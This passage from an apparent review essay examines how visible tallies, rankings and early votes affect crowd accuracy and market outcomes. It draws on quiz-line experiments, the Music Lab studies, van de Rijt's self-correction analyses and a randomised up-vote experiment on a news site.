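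Frey and van de Rijt's model gives a reason. If a share *x* of earlier people answered correctly, the odds that the next person does so are

((1 − *d*) / *d*) · exp(*s*(2*x* − 1)),

where *s* is the strength of social influence. When the tally is evenly split, the second factor is 1 and people answer as they would alone. The table shows where a wrong majority can come to rest, as the share of people in it who still answer correctly.

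| Share wrong when alone (*d*) | *s* = 2 | *s* = 2.5 | *s* = 3 | *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | none | none | 7% |
| 40% | none | none | 19% | 4% |
| 49% | none | 16% | 8% | 3% |

Where the table has "none", only a correct majority can last, whatever the early answers were. Influence must be very strong to sustain a wrong majority on a question that 30% of people get wrong alone, but much weaker influence is enough if 49% do.

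The measured influence, however, was weaker than most of the values in this table. The regression estimates correspond to an *s* of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.9 among the second fifty people online. In the model, a wrong majority on these questions cannot last when *s* is below 2, but recovery can be very slow. If 45% of people get a question wrong alone, *s* is 1.9, and only 30% of the first twenty answers are correct, the model predicts a correct share of about 40% after a hundred people, reaching half only after roughly 700. A line of a hundred would therefore end with a wrong majority even without lock-in. Frey and van de Rijt report no movement, which counts in favour of lock-in, but a drift this slow would be hard to see in a few dozen lines.

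The influence of the tally of earlier answers also kept growing as more people answered, and by the end of a sequence of a hundred people it may have been just strong enough to sustain a wrong majority on the hardest questions.

### Questions that most people get wrong

The model predicts the reverse for questions that most people got wrong on their own. Influence should lower individual accuracy, because people copy a majority that is usually mistaken. But it should raise collective accuracy, because a few correct early answers can occasionally lead to a correct majority in a group that would otherwise have been wrong. The next table gives the results.

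| Groups | Individual accuracy, alone | Individual accuracy, with tally | Collective accuracy, alone | Collective accuracy, with tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 10 to 14 people | 41% | 57% | 35% | 58% |
| Online, 15 people, mixed reward | 42% | 41% | 38% | 37% |
| Online, 15 people, individual reward | 37% | 37% | 30% | 27% |
| Online, 100 people, mixed reward | 38% | 37% | 9% | 30% |

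The groups of 100 fit the prediction about majorities best. When each person is right 38% of the time, the majority of 100 people answering independently is almost always wrong. When people could see the tally, about as many were right as when they answered independently, but the correct answers were concentrated in fewer groups, and more than three times as many majorities were correct. The groups of 15 showed no effect.

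In the laboratory, people who saw the tally were individually more accurate by 16 percentage points, although the model predicts that they would be less accurate. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few early votes for the right answer may have led later people to look at the question differently and see why that answer was right. Models of vote counting do not include this kind of learning. However, the result is based on only five questions and eight groups, and the rise in correct majorities could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

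Across all 30 questions, including these five, the laboratory groups that answered independently had correct majorities in 193 of 240 cases, and the groups that saw the tally had them in 183. The harm from influence on the whole quiz was about half the harm on the easier questions alone. A quiz with more trick questions could have made influence look beneficial.

### When people commit to an answer first but the tally does not show it

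Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2011), in *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*, also put students in line to answer two-option questions. They ran two lines of 31 at one Japanese university and two lines of 52 at another. Each student answered a question first alone, then after seeing the most recent answer, then after seeing more of the earlier answers, and finally after seeing a tally of them all. The questions were hard. For the first quiz, Mori and colleagues picked questions that only one of the five experimenters could answer.

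Except for the first person's answer, the tally included only the answers students gave after seeing it, not the ones they gave alone. For example, when the question was who wrote the "Pathétique" symphony, No. 6, the count after 31 people was 22 for Beethoven and 9 for Tchaikovsky, the correct answer.

The two quizzes together gave 440 lines, one for each question in each group. In the table, a line is "close" if about half of its answers were correct (45% to 55% in the longer lines, 14 to 17 of 31 answers in the shorter ones).

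| What people saw | Clearly wrong lines | Close lines | Clearly right lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else's answers | 94 | 95 | 251 |
| The last five answers | 103 | 59 | 278 |
| All earlier answers | 129 | 15 | 296 |

Close results became uncommon when participants saw the full tally of earlier answers. Of the 240 lines in the 52-person quiz, 137 ended with more than 75% of the answers correct, 62 with less than 35% correct, and 41 in between. Individual accuracy in that quiz rose from roughly 58% to 66%.

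Seeing the full tally hardly changed how often the majority was right. With the tally, 139 of the 440 lines ended in a wrong majority, compared with about 141 without it, assuming about half of the 95 close lines had a wrong majority when people answered alone. The tally turned 17 clearly right lines wrong and 14 clearly wrong lines right. None of the 73 lines on the easiest questions, where at least three-quarters of people were right alone, ended wrong.

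Frey and van de Rijt argue that influence does harm when people don't first contribute an independent vote. The students in Mori and colleagues' experiment first answered independently, but nobody else saw those answers, and the tally still split the lines into two groups. Committing to an answer may make a person harder to sway, but it doesn't let others see that person's independent judgement.

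Mori and colleagues also estimated how people who did not know an answer responded to the full tally of earlier answers. If 60% of earlier people had picked an option, such a person picked it about 64% of the time. If 80% had, the figure was 81%, and if everyone had, it was 86%. They then simulated lines of up to a million people who followed this rule, and found that a wrong majority could last forever only if more than 93.4% of the people in line did not know the answer. Since guessers are right half the time, this corresponds to questions that fewer than about 53% of people get right alone. On easier questions, the majority ended up right if the line was long enough.

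Mori and colleagues say that their lines of 52 people were too short to show this and that their conclusion relies heavily on the simulation, which assumes that people a million places down the line respond to a tally just as students did after 22 answers. Still, both their result and Frey and van de Rijt's suggest looking for lasting mistakes on questions that are close to a coin toss for someone answering alone. This also explains the contrast with Goeree and colleagues' urn experiment, where wrong cascades slowly gave way to right ones. Everyone in that experiment had a signal that was better than chance, while most people facing an obscure quiz question have no information about the answer.

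### Answering first and then revising

In another kind of experiment, everyone answers at once, sees all the answers, and may then change their own. The first tally therefore contains only independent answers.

Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, ran 60 such trials online, each with 20 people and one question. Each question asked whether a quantity was above or below some threshold. One showed a jar of 797 M&M's and asked, in different trials, whether it held more than 275, 350 or 500. "Above" was always right, but fewer people say "above" as the threshold goes up. Becker and colleagues chose thresholds this way so that the majority would start out right in some groups and wrong in others. After their first answer, people twice saw the tally and could revise.

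On average, the share of correct answers rose by 9.3 percentage points in the 33 groups whose majority was right at first and fell by 6.3 points in the 26 groups whose majority was wrong. The share did not fall in any of the 33 groups that started right. Of the 26 that started wrong, 17 got worse, five did not change and four improved. Three of those four were answering a question about the market value of Coca-Cola, and Becker and colleagues suspect that some people used the extra time to look it up.

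Becker and colleagues explain this by pointing out that people who already agree with the majority seldom switch, so most of those who do switch are joining it. People who were right revised their answers less often than people who were wrong (13% against 21%). In experiments with numerical estimates, a difference like that is enough to move the group's average towards the truth, but with votes it was too small to offset the movement towards the majority. In one group, the share who were right fell from 47% to 26% after two rounds. A committee would take the resulting 74% majority as a firm verdict, although one or two people could have tipped the initial vote the other way.

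"Accuracy" in this experiment means the share of correct votes, not whether the majority is correct. Groups that started with a correct majority kept it, and most of the others stayed wrong, so revising after an independent vote changed the size of the correct majorities but barely changed their number. That is better than the ten-point loss that Frey and van de Rijt found with sequential answers, but worse than the phrase "social influence improves accurate groups" suggests.

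*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a similar procedure with questions that have one correct answer, which people can work out by logic, but that tempt them into a particular wrong one. The groups easily went wrong, even though a member who had found the right answer could have shown it was right. People who initially admitted they weren't sure learned more from the others than people who were confident and wrong.

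### Who speaks first

The order of answers can also help a group if those who know more go first. In *Self-organized flexible leadership promotes collective intelligence in human groups*, people answered alone and then again together, each choosing when to speak. Those who had been wrong alone tended to wait longer in the group round, and those who answered late were more likely to change their minds. The later the mistaken people answered, the more the group improved. When they answered early, the group sometimes did worse than without discussion. People seem to have hesitated when unsure, so the better informed went first. In Frey and van de Rijt's lines, people could not choose their place, and a lucky guess at the front had as much influence as an informed answer.

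If the first people to answer share a bias, their answers can keep misleading those who answer later. Stein, Frey and van de Rijt (2023), in *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation*, had 2,000 liberals and 2,000 conservatives judge whether messages were true or false, with earlier ratings shown. In politically mixed communities, seeing these ratings helped later people tell true messages from false ones. Politically segregated communities differed only in the order in which people rated. There, the ratings made later people worse at judging false messages that suited the first raters' views, because those raters believed the messages and influenced the rest.

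### Estimates of a number

Much of the argument about crowds and influence comes from experiments on numerical estimates. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their estimates over five rounds. Some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw every answer and some saw none. Where people saw the others' answers, the estimates drew together and the group as a whole moved further from the truth. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) calls this result disheartening, but the 2012 paper's model implies that influence can help or hurt, depending on how accurate and varied the initial estimates are.

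Other experiments had the opposite result. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, asked people for independent estimates of quantities such as the height of the tallest building, let them discuss the question online and then asked again. The second estimates were more accurate.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people say 80 and 140. Their average, 110, has a squared error of 100. Their individual squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000, and the variance is 900. If both people move to 110, the variance falls to zero, but the group's average stays the same and each person is off by only 10 instead of 20 or 40. Losing variety therefore does harm only if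 the average also moves away from the truth, or if someone takes the new agreement as a sign that the answer must be right.

Becker and colleagues reanalysed Lorenz and colleagues' data and found that the plain average moved closer to the truth in 72% of trials. In Gürçay and colleagues' data, it did so in 55%. The average therefore improved more often in the experiment that people cite as showing harm than in the one they cite as showing benefit.

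Seeing other people's answers can also make a group's average more accurate but its majority vote less accurate. In one group that Becker and colleagues reanalysed, people estimated the calories in a meal that had 729. Their average estimate rose from 435 to 466 after they saw one another's answers, a small improvement. But if they had voted on whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories, the share wrongly saying yes would have risen from 74% to 84%, because people with estimates far above the rest had lowered them towards the average and below 600. For this reason, Becker and colleagues advise groups that must vote to vote independently.

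A group can answer in sequence without losing accuracy when people edit a single shared answer, as Wikipedia contributors do. Mayer and Heck had chains of four or six people answer general-knowledge questions or place European cities on a map. The first person gave an answer, and each later person saw only the current version and could change it. Answers became more accurate along the chain, and the final one was about as accurate as the average of the same number of independent judgements.

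Two features probably protect this design. It shows no tally, so nobody can mistake five copies of one answer for five independent opinions. Someone who knows nothing can also leave the answer as it is without adding weight to it, whereas a voter has to pick a side. In addition, people can move a map entry slightly, which a vote doesn't allow.

### Harder tasks and larger groups

Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) varied both task difficulty and group size in an online experiment with 699 participants. People conformed more on harder tasks and copied more in larger groups. Large groups with a hard task were therefore the most likely to herd, while small groups and groups with easier tasks were more likely to benefit from one another. This fits the quiz experiments, where wrong majorities lasted on the questions people found hardest. It also means that people tend to copy more when the others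 in the crowd know less and their answers are less useful.

*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people and found that showing people the crowd's current answer led to herding and worse crowd performance only in some instances. Average effects therefore depend heavily on which questions the experimenters ask.

### One model for four experiments

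Yang and Grenier tried to explain these differences with a single model, described earlier, in which people mix their own judgement with an exaggerated response to the majority. They applied it to Frey and van de Rijt's two experiments, Mori and colleagues' lines and Becker and colleagues' groups. They kept the response to the majority the same throughout and changed only the weight of social influence, the order in which people answered, the size of the groups and the difficulty of the questions.

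The model predicts that strong influence will split groups into two clusters, one mostly right and one mostly wrong. Yang and Grenier tested this on questions that 40% to 60% of people get right alone, by checking whether a curve with one hump or two fitted the results better. In the three sequential experiments, two humps fitted better when people saw others' answers, and one hump when they did not. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, one hump fitted better in both conditions, though only narrowly when people saw others' answers, and there were only 40 observations. Yang and Grenier attribute this to the experiment having only two rounds of revision. Their model of that experiment does produce two clusters when run for 100 rounds, but nobody has run an experiment that long.

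The model also predicts when influence helps. On questions that most people get right alone, influence lowers collective accuracy if people answer in sequence. If they answer first and then revise, moderate influence raises accuracy and very strong influence lowers it. Each of these effects reverses on questions that most people get wrong alone. The two arrangements differ because chance in the early answers matters more in a sequence.

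Frey and van de Rijt's data support the first half of this rule well, but there is much less support for the claim that moderate influence *helps* groups that answer first. Yang and Grenier draw on Becker and colleagues' finding that groups became more accurate, but those groups already had a correct majority. In the model, groups gain because some that start wrong recover, which happens because everyone in effect makes a new private judgement at every revision. If a group is evenly split on a question that people answer no better than chance, the model gives each person a 50% chance of changing sides in each round. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, fewer than one person in four changed at all.

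The rule for groups that answer first also depends on people over-responding to majorities. If people respond less than proportionally, influence lowers accuracy on the easier questions under both arrangements. Yang and Grenier set the weight of influence by hand to resemble the data, and they compare most results by eye.

Restricting the analysis to questions of middling difficulty also keeps the questions for which the model predicts two clusters and leaves out the easier ones, where early mistakes tended to disappear. It also pools questions that 42% of people get right with questions that 58% get right. If influence always pushed the first kind towards a wrong majority and the second towards a right one, the pooled results would show two clusters even though each question always produced the same majority. Ruling this out requires giving the same question to many separate crowds and checking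 whether they reach different majorities, but Mori and colleagues gave each question to only two crowds.

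## Artificial markets: the same choice run many times with different crowds

Sales figures cannot show how much of a bestseller's success was luck. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter novel, which could mean that they misjudged what readers wanted or that the book later had a lucky start. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, imagine returning the world to the day the book came out and letting history run again several times. If the book became a hit every time, its own qualities would explain its success, but if it became a hit only once, luck must have played a large part.

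Researchers cannot do this with real books, but they can build a small market, open several copies of it and send each visitor to one at random. All the copies offer the same items and start from zero, so if different items win in different copies, the reason is chance. Some differences would appear even if nobody saw anyone else's choices, just as two polls of the same population differ. Researchers therefore need a group that chooses alone, to see how much social influence adds.

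### The Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built such a market for music, called the Music Lab. Between October 2004 and March 2005 it drew 14,341 participants, most of them from a website popular with American teenagers. Participants chose songs to hear from a menu of 48, rated each one they heard from one to five stars, and then decided whether to download it for free. The songs came from almost unknown bands. Salganik and colleagues removed bands that toured widely or already drew many visitors online, and two experts in popular music recognised none of the rest.

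One participant in five joined the independent condition and saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each joined one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. They did not know that other worlds existed.

Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice, with a new independent group and eight new worlds each time. In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in random order in a grid of sixteen rows and three columns. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, while the independent group saw the column in random order.

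Participants followed the crowd in both experiments, and more so with the ranked list. With the grid, they had about a 20% chance of listening to the song with the most downloads at the time, and about a 7% chance of listening to a song of average popularity. With the ranked list, these chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

### Inequality and unpredictability

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share, *m*, which is its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. For *S* songs whose shares add up to 1, it is

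*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ| / (2*S*).

This is 0 if all songs have the same share and close to 1 if one song gets every download.

A song's unpredictability is the average difference in its share of downloads between two worlds, over all pairs of worlds. A song with 10%, 7% and 4% of downloads in three worlds has differences of 3, 3 and 6 percentage points, so its unpredictability is 4 points. The market's unpredictability is the average over all 48 songs. For the independent condition, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the group into two random halves and compared them, which shows how much two crowds differ by chance alone. The table gives the values for the original data listed in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

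| | Grid in random order | List ranked by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, choosing alone | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Inequality, seeing download counts | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Unpredictability, choosing alone | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Unpredictability, seeing download counts | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

The average song had a share of 2.1%, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points between worlds is large. Social influence raised inequality and unpredictability in both experiments. Every world with the ranked list was more unequal than every world with the grid. The ranked list also seems to have made success less predictable, but that evidence is weaker (p ≈ 0.06).

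### How far quality still mattered

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share in the independent condition. The best songs never did very badly in any world and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and Watts calculated how well someone could predict each song's share of downloads in one world of the second experiment. A person who guessed that all 48 songs would do equally well would assign about two in five downloads to the wrong song. A person who knew the songs' shares in the independent condition would still assign about one in three to the wrong song, only a 16% improvement.

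This calculation understates the importance of quality. Influence widens the gaps between songs, so the shares in the independent condition are too even to match those in any world, even when the songs rank in the same order. Salganik and Watts also averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds of each experiment, and the averages from the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. Early luck helped different songs in different worlds, so most of it cancelled out in the averages, which mainly reflected the crowd's tastes.

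In a third experiment, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people who were older, more often male and more international than the earlier participants. About half joined one of two new worlds and saw the ranked list, and the rest chose alone. Success was about as unequal as before, but the new crowd had different tastes, and different songs did well. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, came fifth and sixth in the two new worlds after finishing in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds in the second experiment. Predicting a world in one experiment from a world in the other was no better than guessing that all songs would do equally well.

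The two new worlds also differed less from each other than the earlier worlds had. Their participants listened to 7.2 songs on average, compared with 3.5 in the second experiment. Salganik and Watts suspect that this extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed, although two worlds give only one comparison.

### Popularity affected what people tried

Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that popularity affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. They conclude that people used the download counts to decide what to try, and did not feel pressure from them to like it. Participants were anonymous to one another, so they had little reason to feel such pressure.

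They then built a model with these two steps. The chance that the next listener picks a song is proportional to

*V* (*αA* + *D*),

where *V* is the visibility of the song's position on the page, *A* is the appeal of its title, *D* is its downloads so far, and *α* sets the weight of titles relative to downloads. The listener then downloads the song with a fixed probability, which is the song's quality. The model came close to the inequality and unpredictability of the real markets with *α* at 900 for the grid and 200 for the ranked list. Each world ended with about 1,000 downloads. By then the download counts had about half of the weight with the grid and five-sixths with the list.

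Better songs gain on worse ones in this model, but slowly. Suppose 50% of listeners download one song and 40% download another, the two are equally visible, and titles no longer matter much. If the worse song starts with twice as many downloads, the better song's downloads must grow 32-fold before it catches up.

Krumme and colleagues also simulated a world with the ranked list for 100,000 listens, about 40 times as many as in a real one. Unpredictability fell only from 1.2 to 0.8 points, whereas without influence it fell almost to zero. Downloads per hundred listens rose from about 39 to 51 because people were listening to better songs. Separate crowds can therefore keep disagreeing about which good song is the biggest hit while each gets better at avoiding poor ones.

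### Turning the ranking upside down

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity could become real, using another 12,207 participants. In two worlds, after a normal start, they reversed the ranking that participants saw. The most and least downloaded songs swapped positions and displayed download counts, as did the second and 47th songs, and so on through all 24 pairs.

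For most songs, the false popularity then became real over time, which Salganik and Watts call a self-fulfilling prophecy. The very best songs, however, eventually recovered their popularity. People also downloaded fewer songs in total than they did with the true ranking. The two-step model suggests this happened because the false ranking led people to listen to songs that fewer listeners liked, so fewer listens ended in a download. Market shares alone would not show this loss, because they always add up to 100%.

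### The case for self-correction

Van de Rijt reanalysed the same experiment and stressed the recovery. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the reversal had put the worse song ahead, judging by the independent condition, and its lead then shrank in all 20. Among the second half of participants after the reversal, the song that had fallen from first place to last got more downloads than the song that replaced it, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

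An inferior option can keep its lead only if, at some point, the fraction of new choices it receives is at least as large as its current share. Van de Rijt compared these two numbers in six experiments in which researchers had made an inferior or equally good option look popular. One was the reversed ranking, and the table gives his figures for the other five.

| What people saw | Popularity of the promoted option | Share who then chose it |
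|---|---|---|
| Matching lines, everyone else gives a wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| Matching lines, one other person answers correctly | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing the urn, large majority for the wrong one | 90% | 77% |
| Guessing the urn, smaller majority for the wrong one | 64% | 57% |
| Petitions, over a million signatures against under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Crowdfunding, four early donations against one | 80% | 66% |
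| Two identical wines, one with better ratings | 100% | 66% |
| Wine tainted with vinegar, rated above untainted wine | 88% | 17% |

The first two rows come from the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose experiments in the 1950s used the same kind of task as Deutsch and Gerard's. Five to eight accomplices named a line that plainly did not match, and subjects repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, which people usually cite as evidence of conformity. Van de Rijt points out that subjects still gave the right answer 63% of the time, and that one correct answer from someone else cut the error rate to 9%. If people answered in turn without accomplices, someone would soon give the right answer, and the wrong one would die out.

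The other rows rule out lock-in only for certain shares. Van de Rijt assumes people choose an option more often when it is more popular. If 77% of people guess the wrong urn when it has a 90% share, at most 77% would guess it at any lower share. The wrong urn therefore cannot hold a share between 77% and 90%, and the next row similarly rules out shares between 57% and 64%. But these figures do not show whether it could hold a share of 70% or 95%. For Asch's lines, the argument is complete, because the first row rules out every share above 37%.

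### The Music Lab, early and late

Van de Rijt also reanalysed the first two Music Lab experiments. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely the song ranking in each half matched the ranking in the independent condition. As a benchmark, he made the same comparison for random samples of downloads from the independent condition. The table shows the correlations, averaged over the eight worlds.

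| | Grid, earlier half | Grid, later half | Ranked list, earlier half | Ranked list, later half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds with download counts | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Benchmark | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds. With the grid, later participants ranked the songs almost as people choosing alone did. With the ranked list, a gap remained, though it shrank from 0.26 to 0.09. Each sample also contributed to the ranking that van de Rijt compared it with, which makes the benchmark slightly too high, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

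The one world that got worse used the ranked list. In both halves of that world, a song that was not particularly popular elsewhere beat the song that was most popular in the other seven worlds. Van de Rijt says he cannot tell whether this was chance, but that it conflicts with his claim.

Salganik and colleagues had concluded that more participants would probably not have changed their results, because inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. Van de Rijt's finding is compatible with this because it concerns a different measure. A song that comes first in two worlds, with 20% of downloads in one and 10% in the other, has an unpredictable share but a predictable rank. Van de Rijt accepts that influence exaggerates differences in quality but disputes that it can reverse them for long. Cumulative totals also hide recent changes, since a song that led early can keep a high total after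 new listeners have turned to better songs.

### A longer experiment

None of these experiments ran long enough for a correction to finish, so van de Rijt designed one that would. He asked 5,068 people online to choose between two options in each of seven questions, which covered art, music, wallpaper, houseware, a visual puzzle, environmental ideas and film stars running for president. When people chose alone, between 31% and 41% picked the less popular option, A. Other participants saw a tally that started with 100 to 138 false votes for A and seven to nine for B, so A appeared to have about 93% of the votes. Their own choices then added to the tally.

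The first 100 people to see the tally chose A about half the time, and the next 100 somewhat less often. After that, most people chose B on every question, and B ended with a majority in all seven tallies. Roughly 3,400 people saw the tally for each question.

The initial response suggests that people gave the tally only about a quarter of the weight in their decisions. In Yang and Grenier's model, the tally needs far more weight than that for an inferior option to stay in the lead. People had little reason to learn from the tally, because van de Rijt paid everyone a dollar regardless of their answers.

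### Longer runs and closer choices

Longer runs strengthen van de Rijt's case, but the time a correction takes depends on the size of the false lead. Suppose A is 100 votes ahead of B and 45% of new people choose A. The lead shrinks by ten votes for every hundred people, so it disappears after a thousand. A lead of 10,000 votes would take 100,000 people. Many songs and news stories go out of fashion before then, and everyone who follows the tally in the meantime may get the worse option. Van de Rijt acknowledges that people who manipulate popularity counts could profit during this period.

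New items also keep arriving in real markets, whereas the Music Lab had the same 48 songs throughout. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), 1,008 participants created the new items. Each person chose an image of black and white squares, changed it and added the result to the collection, aiming to make something that later participants would choose. Some participants could see how often others had chosen each image. As the title indicates, showing these counts limited innovation, and a crowd that corrects its choices among existing options cannot make up for options that nobody creates.

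Lock-in happens more easily when people are closely divided between the options. In the quiz experiments, wrong majorities lasted mainly on questions that people answered little better than chance. Van de Rijt chose pairs that divided people, but he analysed only the seven of his twelve questions on which a clear majority preferred the same option in both a pilot study and the main experiment, so his analysis left out the closest choices.

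How much this matters depends on the kind of choice. If 49% of people prefer one wallpaper and 51% another, it does little harm for the crowd to settle on the first. But if 49% of people choose the wrong answer to a factual question and the crowd settles on that answer, most people end up wrong.

### Ranked and restricted displays

Van de Rijt also ran a version of his experiment in which each new person saw only the options that two randomly chosen earlier people had picked. If both had picked A, the computer recorded A as the new person's choice too. Option A locked in on two of the seven questions, the presidential election and the environmental ideas. When offered both options on these questions, people chose A 54% and 55% of the time.

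A simple calculation shows why these small majorities were enough. Let *x* be the share of earlier people who chose A, and *a* the probability that someone offered both options picks A. The next choice is then A with probability

*x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*a*.

This is greater than *x* whenever *a* is above one half. An inferior option with a 93% share therefore no longer needs to attract 93% of new people who have a free choice, only a little over half. On the other five questions, fewer than half chose A, so its share should have shrunk, but very slowly. If *a* is 42%, A's share falls only from 93% to about 90% while the crowd grows tenfold.

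A list ranked by popularity restricts people's view less severely. Van de Rijt argues that songs in neighbouring positions get nearly equal attention, so a better song can overtake the ones just above it and climb the list step by step. Climbing is harder near the top if the first position gets far more attention than the second.

In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) separated the effects of ranking and popularity information. They showed ten science news stories to 1,621 people, each of whom could read one story and recommend it. They ordered the stories by number of recommendations, by quality (the share of a story's readers who had recommended it), or at random. Some participants also saw bars showing each story's popularity. The experiment had 16 separate worlds of about 100 people, four for each arrangement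 in the table.

| Ranking | Popularity bars | Gini coefficient | Average share of the top story |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of recommendations | Yes | 0.57 | 50% |
| By quality | Yes | 0.52 | 35% |
| By quality | No | 0.45 | 27% |
| Random | No | 0.35 | 19% |

When Abeliuk and colleagues ranked stories by recommendations, a different story won in each of the four worlds, and two of the four winners were low quality. When they ranked stories by quality and showed the popularity bars, two good stories each won in two worlds. They conclude that influence does not in itself make a market unpredictable, and that its effect depends on how a site uses it. They also found that neither a story's position nor its popularity affected whether people recommended it after reading it, which supports Krumme and colleagues' two-step account.

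Two features of the experiment weaken this evidence. First, each world produced only about 30 to 50 recommendations, and even the random ranking without popularity bars had a different winner in each world, so some of the variety under the popularity ranking must be chance. Second, the quality ranking pooled data from all 16 worlds, so at any moment every world that used it showed the stories in the same order. This would make the results similar even if the quality estimates were poor. Abeliuk and colleagues note that a real site has only one world from which to estimate quality.

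Self-correction also depends on who is choosing. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeats the Music Lab design with AI agents and newly generated songs, and applies van de Rijt's test. The agents had to select a fixed number of songs, whereas people in the Music Lab decided how many to try. This may matter, because the Music Lab's worlds differed least for the crowd that listened most.

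### Voting on explanations

The experiments with songs and stories measure quality by what people like when they choose alone, so they cannot show that social influence improved a crowd's choices. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, instead measured quality by how much people learned from the explanations a crowd had selected.

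Celis and colleagues set up two short online courses, one in programming and one in art styles, with five lessons each. Ten people in each course answered the questions and explained their answers. Other people, in groups of 25, then voted for the explanations they found good. In three groups, voters saw the current vote counts, with the most popular explanations at the top. In a fourth, they saw no counts, and the explanations appeared in random order. About 100 new people per group then took a test after reading only the two explanations with the most votes for each lesson. Further groups read the two explanations that the researchers had graded highest, or two picked at random.

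People who read explanations chosen by sequential voting reported learning significantly more than people who read those chosen by independent voting. They also scored higher on the test on average, but this difference could have been due to chance. In the art course, they scored significantly higher than people who read the experts' choices. However, outside professors graded the experts' choices higher and found no clear difference between the explanations chosen by the two kinds of voting.

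Sequential voting may have helped by drawing attention to good explanations that voters would otherwise have overlooked. When people in the art course could see the counts, their votes were more concentrated, which fits this account. Celis and colleagues also suggest that voters who can see the current leaders may choose explanations that work well together, whereas the experts graded each explanation separately.

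The comparison used only one group of independent voters in each course. Everyone who read that group's choices saw the same two explanations per lesson, so testing 100 people does not show what another 25 independent voters would have chosen. The ranked order may also explain the difference, since only the sequential voters saw the explanations sorted by votes. Researchers would need many groups of each kind of voter to separate the effect of the voting method from chance.

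## Randomised experiments on live platforms

Researchers can run an artificial market several times, but each item on a live platform has only one history. To separate luck from quality there, they can give randomly chosen items an early vote, donation or good rating and leave the rest alone. Random selection makes the two groups equally good on average, even in ways that nobody can measure. If the chosen items later do better by more than chance would explain, the early advantage caused the difference.

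### One random vote on a news site

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (*Social Influence Bias*, 2013) used this method on a site where users post links and comments and vote them up or down. A comment's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes. From December 2010 to May 2011, each new comment received a false up-vote, a false down-vote or nothing as soon as it appeared. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got the up-vote, 1,942 got the down-vote and 95,290 got neither. UPI (2013) reports that users viewed the 101,281 comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times. At most about 3% of views therefore led to a vote.

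The first person to view a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the first viewer of an untouched comment. This increase is relative, so if 5% of first viewers would normally up-vote a comment, 6.6% would do so after a false up-vote. Comments with a false up-vote ended with scores 25% higher on average. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, Aral gives the site's average score as 1.9, so the gain was about half a vote per comment. He also reports that these comments were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10.

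False down-votes had no lasting effect on average. People who saw one were more likely to vote the comment down, but a larger increase in up-votes offset this. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes this as some people herding on the negative vote and others correcting it. People did not correct false up-votes in the same way. The forum post *Meta* quotes a passage from the paper saying that comments with a false up-vote attracted down-votes about as often as untouched comments did.

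The asymmetry may be specific to the site. Its users mostly voted up, so anything that drew more voters to a comment tended to raise its score. Duncan Watts, who helped design the Music Lab, asked in MIT News whether this positive bias was particular to the site or a general feature of social feedback.

A false vote can raise a score by bringing in more voters or by changing how people vote. Muchnik and colleagues could separate these effects because they observed the same users many times. False up-votes and false down-votes both increased turnout, but the share of up-votes also rose among comparable users, and Aral concludes that some people who usually voted negatively had changed their opinions. The site did not sort comments by popularity, so a false up-vote did not make a comment more prominent. Voting on a comment takes almost no effort and is a public judgement. This may be why popularity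 influenced votes but not downloads of songs that Music Lab participants had already heard.

Herding on up-votes appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. The Stanford economist Matthew Jackson asked whether subjective or emotional topics invite more herding. The evidence for a real difference between topics is fairly weak, however, because the 4,049 up-voted comments averaged fewer than 600 per topic, and the experiment could miss a moderate effect in a topic with few comments.

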